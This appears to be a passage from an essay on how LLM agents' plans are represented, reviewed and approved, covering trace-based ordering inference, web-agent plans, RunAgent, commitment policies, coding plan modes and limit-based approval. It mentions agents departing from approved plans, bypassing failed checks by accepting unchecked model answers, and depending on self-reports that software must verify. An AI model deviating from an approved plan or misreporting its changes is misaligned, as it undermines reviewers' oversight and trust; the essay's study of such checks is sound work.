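In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) infer the graph from the different orders in which agents have completed the same task, so people don't always have to write it by hand. In their example, an agent sets up a cloud server. It has to create a private network first, and it starts the server last. In between, it can create a subnet before or after creating and configuring a security group. If successful runs use both orders, that is evidence that the order doesn't matter.

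The program compares each choice an agent made with the steps whose prerequisites were complete at that point, then calculates a probability for each possible ordering constraint. This avoids counting every possible sequence, which would be #P-hard.

Li and colleagues treat a missing constraint as a worse error than an unnecessary one, because it can make a run crash rather than only slow the work down. They therefore suggest keeping any constraint with a probability of at least one third. The program also needs runs that vary enough, because if every agent happened to create the subnet first, the logs would contain no evidence that another order works.

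The same method could help with plans like Liu and colleagues'. If agents that wrote a reproduction test before navigating often fixed the bug, that would support leaving the two phases unordered. But the method learns only from whether runs succeeded. In the toy-car factory, every run with an early chassis would count as a success, so the program would learn to permit an early chassis even though it blocks the fire door.

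### Steps that the agent fills in later

Many agents begin with abstract steps and choose the details as they go. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared such plans with ones based on expert annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. Plans that GPT-5 nano wrote in ordinary language had 5.5 steps on average, while the human plans had 3.0. The model omitted only 4.2% of the human steps but split 29.5% of them into smaller ones, so its plans left the agent less to decide along the way. In addition, 29.4% of the model's steps didn't correspond to any human step.

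A change in what a step means could matter more to a reviewer than the extra detail. One human plan specified Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The model's version set the filter to cars from before 2015, which removed the lower limit and excluded 2015. Changing the ordering constraints would not fix this error.

An HTN executor can use only methods listed in advance, but language-model agents often invent the method at run time. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works through a plan written in ordinary language. For each step, the software chooses whether to use an existing tool, write and run Python code, or have the language model answer directly. The plan's author can require one of these by putting a keyword before the step.

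RunAgent checks each result against constraints it derives from the task and tries again if the result fails. But after a set number of failures, it accepts a direct answer from the language model so that it can finish the plan. Someone who approved the plan because of the checks might prefer that RunAgent stop instead.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for how far ahead an agent should commit when it can't see everything. A conservative agent plans only from what it has observed, which resembles least commitment. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when an action fails.

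The two policies solved similar shares of the problems. In a navigation game, conservative agents had far fewer failed attempts. Aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model when they had reliable statistics about the layout, but only slightly fewer without them. They also tended to treat likely facts as certain. Huang and colleagues recommend the conservative policy when a failed action would have serious consequences or be irreversible, as it might in a laboratory.

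That policy gives a reviewer less to examine at the start, because the conservative agent may offer only its next subgoal, while the aggressive agent presents a whole plan based partly on guesses. A reviewer could approve each part of the conservative plan as it appears, or approve limits that apply to all of them.

### What coding products ask users to approve

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode. According to *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), the agent first explores the code, then drafts a plan that lists the files it intends to change and how. The developer can ask for revisions before approving the plan. The plan is ordinary text and does not mark which details are firm commitments, which are guesses and which the agent may change.

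Approving a plan mainly gives the agent permission to begin. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose planner can only read files. Once the user approves the plan, the main agent works through it with its full set of tools and tracks progress on a task list. The list can remind the agent of the plan, but it doesn't by itself prevent the agent from departing from it.

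Felder and colleagues cite interviews in which some experienced developers nevertheless assumed that the agent would follow the plan, and so reviewed its code less thoroughly. Given Liu and colleagues' findings, this is risky, at least with the models they tested.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a plan cover eight things before the user approves it:

- the intended outcome and what the work excludes;
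- the inputs and authoritative files;
- every file or system that will change;
- the steps in order;
- decisions that a person still has to make;
- the tests or other evidence for each important result;
- effects outside the project; and
- a way to undo the work.

This would be a much better basis for approval than a list of steps alone. The item on outside effects might have revealed the blocked fire door, and the item on evidence makes missing validation obvious. But the handbook has no item on which steps could safely change places. A developer can't tell from a numbered list whether step 3 needs the result of step 2 or just happens to come after it.

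*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system for automated laboratories in which the user approves limits instead: which samples the agent may use, the objective, the maximum number of injections into the instrument, and the method. The agent then chooses individual experiments without asking again. Software checks each one against the approved limits, so compliance doesn't depend on the agent remembering the plan.

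Coding work is harder to limit this way, because nobody can list every acceptable edit in advance. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that, before carrying out a plan, the agent look for ambiguities that could affect the result and ask the user about any it can't resolve. Before reporting back, the agent would review any important changes it made along the way. This second review depends on the agent noticing and recording its own departures from the plan. A program can detect some departures without the agent's cooperation, for example by checking the log to see whether any tests ran after the last edit.
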